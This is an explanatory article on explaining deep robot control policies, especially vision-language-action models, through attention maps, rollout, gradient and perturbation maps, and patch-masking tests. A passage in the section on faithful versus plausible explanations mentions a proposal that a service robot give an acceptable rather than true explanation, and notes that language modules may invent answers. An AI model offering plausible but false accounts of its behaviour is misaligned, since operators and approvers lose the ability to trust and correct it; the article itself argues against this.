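# Explaining deep robot control policies to human operators: attention maps, Shapley attributions and neuro-symbolic controllers

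## What a robot policy computes and what its operators need to know

A robot control policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In much of current robotics, that function is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Such a network can move an arm well without explaining to the people around it why the arm moved as it did. Explainable robotics, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), tries to provide that explanation. Its methods range from heat maps laid over camera images to controllers written partly as rules, and its intended users range from machine-learning engineers to the worker standing next to the arm.

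### From joint angles to a movement

Take an arm with seven joints that has to bring its gripper to a given point. A small policy for this job takes in 17 numbers: seven joint angles, seven joint speeds and the three coordinates of the target. Call that list *o*. The network multiplies *o* by a table of weights, adds some constants, squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1, and then multiplies and adds once more to get seven joint commands, *a*:

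*a* = W₂ tanh(W₁*o* + b₁) + b₂

With 64 units in the middle, the policy consists of 1,607 constants. The robot's computer might evaluate the formula 20 times a second, and each movement changes the joint angles that enter the next evaluation. An operator could read all the constants, which would fit on a few pages, but would still not know why the elbow swung out, because none of them stands for anything like "the elbow is too high".

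A policy π is deterministic if it maps each state to one action, π(*s*) = *a*, and stochastic if it gives a probability to each possible action, π(*a*|*s*) (notation from Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A robot usually has only an observation, which is the part of the state that its sensors pick up.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is also a policy in this sense, but a far larger one. Its inputs are camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) classes VLAs as robotic foundation models, which are broadly trained models that adapt to new tasks or robots with little extra engineering. Many VLAs have two parts. A vision-language model, the backbone, turns the images and instruction into an internal representation, which is again a large collection of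 numbers. An action decoder, often called the "action expert" in papers, turns that representation into movements. In *DM0* (2026), for instance, the backbone builds on a language model of about 1.7 billion parameters, and the decoder uses intermediate results stored in the backbone.

The decoder in *DM0* uses flow matching, as does the one in π0.5, a VLA that *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes. It starts with random numbers *x*, one for each command over a short stretch of the future. A network *v* takes *x*, the stage *t* of the process and the representation *c* of the scene and instruction, and computes the direction in which to shift *x*. In the simplest version, the decoder repeats the step *x* ← *x* + *v*(*x*, *t*, *c*)/K for K rounds, turning the noise into an action chunk, a block of successive movements.

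This complicates any explanation in two ways. First, the starting noise is also an input, so the same image and instruction can produce somewhat different movements. Second, an action is a block of numbers, so anyone who asks why the robot "did that" must first specify which number they mean, such as the sideways motion of the gripper or the moment it closed.

### How training lets in the wrong cues

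In reinforcement learning, the robot, often a simulated one, tries out movements and receives a number called the reward after each. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through the task, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the recorded movements. VLAs are trained mostly by imitation learning on large collections of demonstrations.

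A policy trained by imitation may learn to rely on inputs that have nothing to do with the task, because any input that predicts the demonstrator's movement lowers the training error. An operator might want to know when this has happened. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the problem by splitting the observation into task-relevant factors *u*, such as the instruction and the position of the object, and irrelevant factors *v*, such as the camera viewpoint and the background. The right action depends only on *u*. However, if *u* and *v* are not independent in the training data, *v* also predicts the action, and the network may come to rely on this spurious cue.

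How strong the cue can become depends on how varied the data is. Xing and colleagues consider two separately recorded batches of demonstrations that share no viewpoints or tasks. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (each factor determines the other), the tie between *u* and *v* is 4/(C + 4), where C measures variety as the sum of both factors' entropies within each batch, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per batch, C is 0 and the tie is 1, so the viewpoint alone identifies the task. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks in each batch, C is 12 and the tie falls to 0.25. The viewpoint still indicates which batch a scene resembles, but it is less informative about the task. To demonstrate the effect in the real world, they trained a VLA on one instruction seen only from viewpoint A and another seen only from viewpoint B. Given B's instruction from viewpoint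 A, the robot carried out A's.

### A table of groceries and three people

Suppose a robot arm faces a table holding six groceries, including ketchup, milk and butter, with a basket to one side. Someone types "put the ketchup in the basket", and a person stands by with a stop button. The scene follows LIBERO-Object, a suite of ten simulated tasks for testing robot policies. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes each task as naming one grocery item to place in the basket, with the other items as distractors. The grasp and destination change little between tasks, so the instruction mainly needs to specify the item. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with the same task, so the scene alone may be enough to infer what to do.

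Suppose the demonstrations were recorded with a blue mat on the table whenever the robot was asked for ketchup and a grey mat whenever it was asked for milk. As long as the mats and requests are paired this way, nobody watching can tell a policy that chooses an object by the mat's colour from one that follows the instruction. If someone asks for milk while the blue mat is on the table, the policy that relies on the mat will fetch ketchup.

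The live supervisor has to decide whether to press the stop button now, which depends on where the arm is heading and whether that is the item someone asked for. Kube and colleagues give a median top speed of 1.1 metres per second for common collaborative robots, which work beside people. At that speed the gripper covers 40 centimetres in less than four tenths of a second, and at a cautious 0.2 metres per second it takes two seconds. The supervisor needs part of that time to see the movement, judge it and press the button. An explanation that requires hundreds of extra runs of the policy, or that takes study to understand, will probably come too late. Action chunks help a little, because the decoder has already computed the next stretch of movement and a display could show it before the arm gets there.

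Once the robot has put the ketchup in the basket instead of the milk, a failure analyst, typically an engineer, must find the cause and choose a repair, such as new demonstrations or a different camera position. The analyst needs to know which input or part of the network produced the reach towards the ketchup, and what change would have sent the arm to the milk. The analyst has hours or days to work on this, and can rerun the policy on the recorded scene as often as necessary if someone kept the images, joint readings, instruction and random starting numbers.

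The approver, who signs the robot off for use, has to judge under what conditions the policy will take the wrong item in future, how often, and whether a supervisor would catch it in time. Approval may take weeks, and it needs that long because an accurate explanation of one reach is little help in predicting the next thousand. Explanations are also only part of the approval file. Kube and colleagues found that writers on industrial robotics treat certification under safety standards, such as ISO 10218 for robot systems, as a condition of acceptance.

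*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023), a review written with human operators in mind, distinguishes operators from developers. Developers want to understand the algorithm's inner workings. Operators need to judge when to trust the system, when to take control and when to give it further advice. To do that, they must be able to infer how it will probably behave in a given situation, without having to ask where the numbers come from.

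### What users ask for

Explainability and trust is one of eleven recurring demands that Kube and colleagues identified in 125 works on industrial robotics. By their reading, industry expects clear explanations of a robot's behaviour and status to support acceptance, oversight and safe collaboration. Another demand is real-time performance on modest computers near the robot, which limits the time and computing power available for a live explanation. These demands are in the words of researchers and engineers, and a machine operator would describe them quite differently.

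*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports interviews in manufacturing. Interviewees thought that new operators would be thankful for any assistance, including explanations, but that graphs and dashboards were no use to operators. Team leaders could use graphs alongside text. Process engineers, who debug the process and improve it over the long run, were deeply interested in understanding it. One interviewee warned against tailoring explanations to each operator, because a team leader or engineer called over to help would then face an unfamiliar display.

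An experienced operator may want a comparison between actions. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) considers pulp mill workers who can accept or reject recommended actions. They may want to know why the system recommended this action over the one they preferred. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced the other outcome. In the grocery table example, it would be "with a grey mat, the arm would have gone for the milk".

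The standard tools of explainable AI fit these wishes poorly. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that sense and adapt to factory workers, argues that the usual feature scores make sense to data scientists but rarely give people on the factory floor anything to act on. Its example is a fatigue monitor that shows physiological signs and a fatigue score on a dashboard, with no way to turn them into an instruction for the workstation. Alt, Zahn and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics*, found the same problem with an interface for tuning robot programs. Their 12 participants mostly understood where the data came from, but did not fully understand a plot of how much each program setting mattered to the network's prediction. All 12 had a university degree and knew robotics, so shop-floor workers are unlikely to find the plot easier.

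The largest collection of questions is about household robots. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing chores and gathered 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Details of execution were the most common subject, at 21.4%, followed by the robot's capabilities, at 12.6%. The participants rated questions about how the robot would handle difficult hypothetical situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct as the most important. Why-questions, a main focus of explainable AI, ranked second to last in importance. This ranking may not carry over to industry, because the participants had nothing at stake and mostly watched robots succeed. Someone dealing with a robot's mistake has more reason to ask why. Still, "what would you do if" is close to the question an approver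 needs answered, and an explanation of a single past movement does not answer it.

### Explaining afterwards, or building it readable

A post-hoc explanation leaves the trained network unchanged and uses a separate method to explain it. The result may be a heat map of attention (the weights the network uses to combine parts of its input) or a set of Shapley values, which divide an action among the inputs. The alternative is a controller designed to be readable. Saulières lists rules, decision trees, equations and short programs among the forms such a policy can take. For example, if the arm follows the rule "If the gripper is empty and the named item is in view, reach for the named item", that rule is the reason it reaches.

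Readable controllers avoid the risk that an explanation misdescribes the controller, but only for the part that consists of rules. Something still has to identify the milk in the camera image, and in practice that will often be a neural network. This is why there is interest in hybrids, which put a symbolic layer of rules or plans on top of learned parts. A decision tree trained to imitate a VLA is readable, but it is still a post-hoc explanation because the VLA controls the arm. VLAs that produce text before they act call for the same caution. *DM0* has a mode that generates written reasoning and then feeds it to the decoder, but this does not establish how much the movement depends on the text.

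Vouros leaves open whether adding explanation modules to a finished system is enough or whether designers must plan for explanation from the start, and expects the answer to vary with the domain. Vouros is firm, however, that nobody should decide this by assuming that readable models must be less accurate.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the policy's actions. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation is useful if it helps someone make a better decision. The same explanation can rate very differently on these three qualities, as the grocery table shows.

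Suppose someone asks a robot for the ketchup and the arm reaches for it, but only because a blue mat is on the table. A screen shows a heat map with the bottle highlighted in red and the caption "reaching for the ketchup, as instructed". This explanation is plausible but false. For the approver it is worse than no explanation, because it suggests that the robot would bring milk if asked for milk.

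Now suppose the screen shows a faithful explanation as several hundred numbers, one for each image patch, with the largest scattered along the edge of the mat. The live supervisor has only a second or two to look and sees noise, so the explanation is neither plausible nor useful to them. The failure analyst, who has an afternoon to study the same numbers, may notice that the high scores trace the outline of the mat and so find the fault. An explanation's usefulness depends on the decision it has to support and the time available to make it.

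An explanation can be useful even if it is neither faithful nor plausible. Suppose the robot gets the milk wrong on blue mats, and the evening shift happens to use blue mats and put the basket on the left. The explanation "The robot gets the milk wrong when the basket is on the left" sounds absurd, and the basket has no influence on the policy. Yet a supervisor who relies on it will be ready when the errors occur, as long as the evening shift keeps the basket on the left.

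Anyone who can stop a robot or must sign off on its use needs faithful explanations, because the cases that matter to them are the ones outside the behaviour seen so far. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that a service robot might do better to give an explanation its user will understand or accept than the true one, as long as it plausibly accounts for the behaviour the user is likely to see. That may be harmless for a person who only wonders why a delivery robot took the long way round a building. Language models make plausible but false explanations easier to produce, because their fluent inventions tend to be plausible. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a question-answering module without access to the robot's logs may make up its answers.

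The three qualities also need different evidence. Asking people whether an explanation convinces them measures only its plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change what the robot sees, for example by swapping only the blue mat for a grey one, and check whether the arm changes course. To test usefulness, they have to give the explanation to some of the people who face the actual decision and not to others, then count how often each group presses the button when it should.

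## Drawing attention and saliency maps from a policy

Engineers often try a heat map first when explaining a VLA, because the network has already computed most of the numbers needed to draw one. VLAs consist largely of transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly pass information between parts of the input. Attention weights set how much information each part takes from every other part. A program can save these weights while the robot moves and overlay them on the camera image. But there are a great many weights, and different selections can produce quite different heat maps of the same movement.

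### The attention formula and the steps to a map

A transformer works on tokens, each a list of numbers that stands for one piece of the input. For example, *Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cuts camera images of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 16 × 16 grid of 256 image tokens. The words of the instruction and the movements in the action chunk also become tokens.

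An attention layer multiplies each token by three learned tables of weights to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where *d* is the number of entries in a query. This formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights of each token *i* add up to 1. The layer's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. *ACG* (2025), which deals with flow-matching robot policies, gives the same operation in the usual shorthand, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each layer runs several of these calculations side by side, in so-called heads, and adds their combined result to what the token already contained.

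If *i* is an action token and *j* an image patch, αᵢⱼ is a candidate for the brightness of that patch. Making the map takes five steps:

1. Run the policy on one set of inputs, with known starting noise, and save the attention weights.
2. Pick the action tokens to explain, such as the first few movements of the chunk.
3. Take the weights from those tokens to the patches of one camera image, leaving out words and joint readings.
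4. Combine the weights from all the chosen heads and layers into one number per patch.
5. Arrange the numbers in the 16 × 16 grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

The smooth glow around a bottle in a published map comes from the enlargement. The network itself supplies only 256 numbers.

Most of the choices are in the fourth step, and there is no standard for them. *Look Before Acting* (2026) uses the shallow layers, where it finds the link between actions and image regions reliable. *ATA* (2026) takes one layer, averages over its heads and uses only the last query token. *DTP* (2026) combines all layers, giving more weight to those with a larger share of their attention on the image. All three use their maps to steer the policy, for instance by removing low-attention or distracting patches, and a choice that raises the success rate may not give the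 most faithful map.

### Rollout, gradients and value vectors

Raw attention weights are harder to interpret in deeper layers, because each patch's token there also carries information from other patches. Suppose an action token in layer 2 gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch on the ketchup bottle and 0.1 to a patch on the blue mat, but in layer 1 the bottle patch gave 0.9 to the mat patch and only 0.1 to itself. A raw map of layer 2 shows a bright bottle, even though much of the information the action token gets from the bottle patch comes from the mat.

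*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces this mixing back to the input. Rollout averages each layer's weights over the heads to get a table A, then averages A with the identity matrix to account for the content each token keeps, giving Â = 0.5A + 0.5I. It then multiplies these adjusted tables across all layers, R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁. In the example, the action token's row in layer 2 becomes 0.45 for the bottle, 0.05 for the mat and 0.5 for itself. The bottle's row in layer 1 becomes 0.55 for itself and 0.45 for the mat. If the mat patch and the action token drew only on themselves in layer 1, the bottle scores 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25 and the mat 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.05 ≈ 0.25. The two scores are about equal, even though the action token's layer 2 weights favored the bottle nine to one.

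Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the input words by how much blanking out each one changed the prediction, then compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained network that judged the sentiment of sentences, both agreed poorly with the gradients (0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout), so the gain may not carry over to a VLA. Rollout also leaves out everything a transformer does between its attention layers. In their work on robots, Cui and colleagues apply rollout only within the action decoder, after the patches have already exchanged information in the vision encoder and the backbone. If the colour of the mat reached the bottle's token there, the map would show its influence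 as attention to the bottle.

Rollout is also limited because it gives the same map for every output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. For an arm, the sideways motion and the closing of the gripper would share one map. Gradient weighting avoids this by computing the map for one chosen number *y* from the action chunk, such as the sideways command. It multiplies each attention weight by ∂y/∂αᵢⱼ, the rate at which *y* would change if that weight rose slightly. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) sets negative products to zero before averaging over heads and applying rollout. This makes the map cleaner but hides any patch that held the movement back. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) adapts gradient weighting to flow-matching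 decoders.

Attention weights also don't account for the size of each token's value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector after the layer's output projection. If two patches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their projected value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0, their contributions are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. The patch with a quarter of the other's attention contributes five times as much by this measure. The measure leaves out direction, so two patches can both score high even if their contributions cancel each other. Jiang and colleagues use this kind of weighting to compare how much the instruction, the image and the robot's state each contribute.

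In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that in one layer of π0.5, the marker that opens the input sequence received 78% of the attention, while all image patches together received 1.2%. The marker's value vector had a length of 0.73, against a median of 12.5 for the patches. Multiplying attention weight by value-vector length reduces the marker's lead over the image from 65-fold to roughly fourfold.

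A small value vector can still affect the robot. When Zheng and colleagues set the marker's value vector to zero, the actions changed and success rose by 13.2 percentage points in one run of 250 simulated episodes and by 6.0 in another. Replacing it with the marker's value vector from a different scene changed almost nothing, so the marker apparently adds much the same offset to the actions in every scene. A heat map cannot show this effect because the marker is not part of the image.

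### Maps that need no attention weights

A gradient map scores each pixel *p* by |∂y/∂p|, the rate at which the command *y* would change if the pixel changed slightly. It takes one backward pass through the network and works for any policy that has gradients, including the small one with 17 inputs. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the policy responds the same way to all shades of blue, the gradient on the blue mat is close to zero, even though a grey mat would send the arm to a different item.

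Perturbation maps use larger changes to the input than gradient maps do. Greydanus and colleagues (2017) introduced them for networks that play video games in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, because the gradient maps of the time were generally poor. They blurred a small area of the screen, ran the network again and scored the area by how much the output changed. Repeating this across the screen and from frame to frame produced a saliency video.

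With a VLA, both runs need the same starting noise, or the noise will account for part of the difference. The method is also too slow for live supervision, though a failure analyst can wait for the result. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a latency of 220 milliseconds for π0.5. At that rate, covering 256 patches one after another takes nearly a minute per camera image.

### Ten rounds of attention for one movement

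A flow-matching decoder attends to the image again each time it refines the noise. *π0.5* and its relatives commonly use ten refinement steps. *MambaAct* (2026) notes that the backbone processes the image and instruction once, while the decoder runs at every step. The decoder that Zheng and colleagues measured has 18 layers and 50 action tokens. With ten steps, it produces 10 × 18 × 50 = 9,000 weights per head for every image patch before the arm moves.

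The half-finished actions differ from step to step, so the queries and attention weights differ too. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses attention from only the last step, while Cui and colleagues average over a fixed selection of steps. A map from the last step shows attention when the policy has almost finished generating the action, so it may miss an earlier step that determined which item the arm would reach for.

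*VLA Knows Its Limits* also found that all the actions in a chunk of π0.5 attend to the same image and word tokens with nearly identical weights. An operator who wants to know why the gripper closes late in the chunk rather than early will get almost the same map for both moments.

### Bright patches on an empty table

Attention maps of image transformers often highlight uninformative background areas. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced this to the models reusing some background patches for internal computation. The tokens for these patches develop unusually large norms and show up as artifacts in the maps. The researchers fixed this by adding registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and that the model can use for this computation instead.

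*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the problem while debugging a VLA based on π0.5. Whatever was in view, the maps highlighted the same few cells in each camera's image, and the 12 brightest received 31.9% of all image attention. A few oversized position codes, the vectors that encode where in the image a patch lies, caused this. One had a length of 313, against an average of 22. Because the softmax weights must add up to 1, attention that was not needed elsewhere had collected on these cells.

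Adding registers did not fix this by itself. Larchenko and colleagues also had to copy the oversized codes into the registers partway through training and give each affected cell the average code of its neighbours. Afterwards the maps followed the grippers and the objects, including a bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. The before-and-after pictures show different tasks and use different colour scales, so the comparison is rough. They also have no evidence that the change made the robot more successful.

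Bright background patches are not always empty, however. Cui and colleagues found that when a vision encoder learns from robot data, information about object locations and depth can end up in background patches. *Acting Through Registers* (2026) examined a policy built on a video model and concluded that such outlier patches are more than numerical artifacts, although masking patches on relevant objects often changed the action more. A bright patch of bare table next to the ketchup looks the same on the map whether it is collecting spare attention, it holds the bottle's position, or the policy has learned to rely on the table itself.

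Adding registers usually requires more training, so the clean map an approver sees comes from a different policy than the one that produced the messy map. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a method that avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the outliers and editing their activity while the network runs, though this edit still changes the network's computation.

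### What maps have shown about robots and game players

*Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) applied attribution to robot arms in three simulated tasks and one real one. Kim and Choi relied mainly on relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. To get one result for the whole arm, they weighted each joint by how far its torque moves the gripper. The image's share of the relevance was about 60% when the arm inserted a peg, but only 20% to 35% in the reaching and door-opening tasks, with joint and gripper readings making up the rest. The image mattered most at the start of a movement, when the joint angles don't yet reflect where the target is. The image's share rose again when they moved the target partway through.

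In Kim and Choi's heat maps for the door-opening task, image points irrelevant to the task scored higher than the others, yet the arm opened the door. Kim and Choi concluded that a policy can succeed without relying on the relevant features. The maps may instead have been wrong. Three attribution methods agreed on the broad split of importance between image and joints, but that does not confirm which parts of the image mattered, and the study did not mask the irrelevant points to see whether the arm would move differently.

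Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) followed up their maps with experiments in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the relevance within each object on the screen and tracked each object's share throughout training. They call these shares attention, but they are not transformer attention weights. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms ended up with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while A2C and PPO agents scored about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had low relevance for all the agents, had no measurable effect. QR-DQN had matched A2C and PPO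 in the normal game, so its score alone would not have revealed the weakness.

Another case from Selder and colleagues is less convincing. A simulated arm that pressed coloured buttons relied heavily on its joint readings, which suggested that it had memorized where the buttons were. To check, they trained new agents with buttons that moved, and the relevance of the buttons rose. But they did not test the original agents with moving buttons, and the new agents performed far worse at the task.

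### From an attention picture to a claim about distractors

Checks like the one in Breakout are rare. Selder and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Atrey and colleagues, which found experimental verification for only 7% of interpretability claims. Robot papers often present attention maps by themselves as evidence. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares a diffuse map from a baseline policy with a sharper one from its own policy. Since its training uses human gaze to guide the attention, the sharper map mainly shows that this training worked. *VLA-Trace* (2026) is more systematic, measuring how much the brightest patches overlap with the robot and the objects. In a task with a stove and a moka pot, the attention moved from one to the other at the right stage. Measuring overlap guards against hand-picked frames, but it does not show whether the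 arm's movement depended on those patches.

Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the attention maps of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which they train with the help of a second network that predicts the outcomes of actions. The maps show high attention on the gripper, handles and bowls, and low attention on wall tiles and countertops. From this they infer "strong immunity to visual distractor noise".

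The inference has several gaps. In one of their figures, only the top 3% to 10% of the attention mass is coloured, so most of the attention could lie on the background without showing. Even if the background received little attention, its value vectors could be large, as in the example of the two patches. The bright patches on a bowl may also carry information from elsewhere in the scene. Brightness is also an unreliable guide to importance. *Beyond Attention Magnitude* (2026) found that removing the image tokens with the highest attention improved performance in some manipulation tasks.

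The success rates that Liu and colleagues report for 12 simulated two-armed tasks are better evidence. Their policy succeeded in 85.7% of attempts in clean scenes and 86.1% in scenes with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds. The base policy, without their training method, scored 80.1% and 80.2%. Neither policy did worse in the randomized scenes, so the method improved performance on this test without making the policy less sensitive to distractions. An average over random scenes can also miss a policy's reliance on one particular cue, such as a mat whose colour matched the instruction throughout training.

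Immunity to distractors is a strong claim for a VLA, since *TAG* (2026) identifies reaching for the wrong object, or narrowly missing the right one, as a dominant weakness of these policies in cluttered scenes. Supporting the claim for the grocery robot would require running the policy on many pairs of scenes that differ only in a distractor, such as milk standing closer to the ketchup or a grey mat in place of the blue one, with the same instruction and starting noise. The planned movement should stay nearly the same within each pair. Inferring immunity from the maps would also require showing that policies with darker backgrounds in their maps are less easily distracted than policies with brighter ones.

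## Testing a map by changing what the robot sees

If a heat map correctly highlights the ketchup bottle as important, the arm should behave differently when the bottle is removed from the camera image. Anyone who can run the policy can check this by hiding the highlighted patches, rerunning the policy and comparing the result with a run that hides the same number of patches elsewhere. These tests grew partly out of a debate about text classifiers, and much of that debate also applies to robots.

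### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then use a single attention layer to predict something about it, such as whether a film review is positive.

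Neither idea was reliably true. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, agreement between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. In one negative review, the learned weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for very different weights that would leave the output unchanged, and found a set that highlighted "was". The network's score stayed at 0.01, so the two heat maps would have given different explanations for the same prediction.

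*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that this search had separated the weights from the network that computes them. The network would not have produced the weights on "was" on its own, so it is odd to treat them as a rival explanation. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such substitute weights perform less reliably than learned ones. But one of their tests did find alternative weights through training, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) interprets this as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

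When Jain and Wallace replaced the reading network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the attention weights' agreement with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. Attention weights were a better guide when each word's representation contained only information about that word. In a VLA, the image patches exchange information over many layers before the action decoder attends to them, so a VLA probably resembles the original network more than the simple one.

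### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether a map changes when the network does. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps each time. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

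Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores image regions by the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge how much they had changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the rank correlation of the signed scores had fallen to about zero almost immediately.

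An engineer can run the same check on a robot policy by randomizing the decoder's weights and redrawing the map. If the map still highlights the bottle, it shows what stands out in the image and is little help in explaining the policy. A map that passes the check may still be wrong, and the result depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed on these. A table with six groceries is therefore a better test scene than one bottle on a bare surface, where almost any method will highlight the bottle.

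In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) used a modified version of Grad-CAM to investigate why Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, performed much worse in an industrial simulation even though the tasks and images had changed little. They concluded that Octo coped poorly with new visual conditions and was weak at connecting words to the scene. Grad-CAM passed its checks on image classifiers, so a version modified for a robot policy needs to be checked again.

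### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that only three of 46 claims (7%) based on saliency maps of game-playing agents had experimental support. They then tested three claims themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could move individual objects.

In Breakout, an agent can knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up behind them. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel with them. The saliency at the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern. This counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. The map could still be right, because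 the agent may have responded to the tunnel in one place and ignored it in another.

Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, gave a different result. The score display was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, although the score should have no bearing on where to go. When the researchers froze the display, made it count down or filled it with random numbers, the agent collected less reward, usually because it died early. The agent was therefore relying on the score display, as the map suggested. But the display stayed about equally bright under every change, and the correlation between changes in brightness and changes in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27, so someone looking at the maps could not have told which changes would reduce the reward most.

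The third claim was that enemies appear brighter on the maps when they are close to the player, which the researchers had also thought while watching the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim so that an experiment can refute it, by saying which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour that leads to. For the grocery robot, the claim might be "The ketchup bottle is bright, so the policy has located the ketchup, and the arm will follow the bottle if someone moves it." They also distinguish between altering pixels and altering the state of the game. Shifting a wall of bricks produces a picture the game could show, unlike blurring a square of the image. On a real table, someone has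 to alter the state by hand for every trial, by moving the bottle or swapping the mat. Hiding patches of the image is easier because a program can do it thousands of times.

### Hiding patches and keeping patches

A patch test has five steps:

1. Compute the map for the current camera images and rank the patches by brightness.
2. Hide the top *k* per cent and rerun the policy with the same instruction, joint readings and starting noise. This is the masking test.
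3. Hide the whole image, then reveal only the top *k* per cent. This is the insertion test.
4. Repeat both tests with the same number of randomly chosen patches.
5. Measure how far the planned movement shifts. In separate runs, let the robot act on the altered images and count how often it completes the task.

Ten percent of 256 patches is about 26. Masking tests whether the policy depends on those patches, and insertion tests whether they are enough on their own. Random patches serve as a comparison because covering a tenth of an image can disrupt a network's output no matter which part is covered.

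Agrawal and colleagues tested their method, GRAF-VLA, in this way on Evo-1, a small VLA with a flow-matching decoder. They hid each patch by removing its content as it entered the vision encoder. They compared GRAF-VLA with raw attention from the shallow layers, as in *Look Before Acting*, and with raw attention from all layers. In each condition, they ran ten episodes per task on 50 simulated tasks in Meta-World, where the policy has one camera, and 40 tasks in LIBERO, where it has two. The program computed a new map at every new observation and used it to choose which patches to hide or keep.

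Success rates in per cent when the robot acted on the altered images:

| Test | Random patches | Raw attention, shallow layers | Raw attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, hide 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, hide 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, keep 10% | 7.0 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Meta-World, keep 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, hide 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
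| LIBERO, hide 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, keep 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
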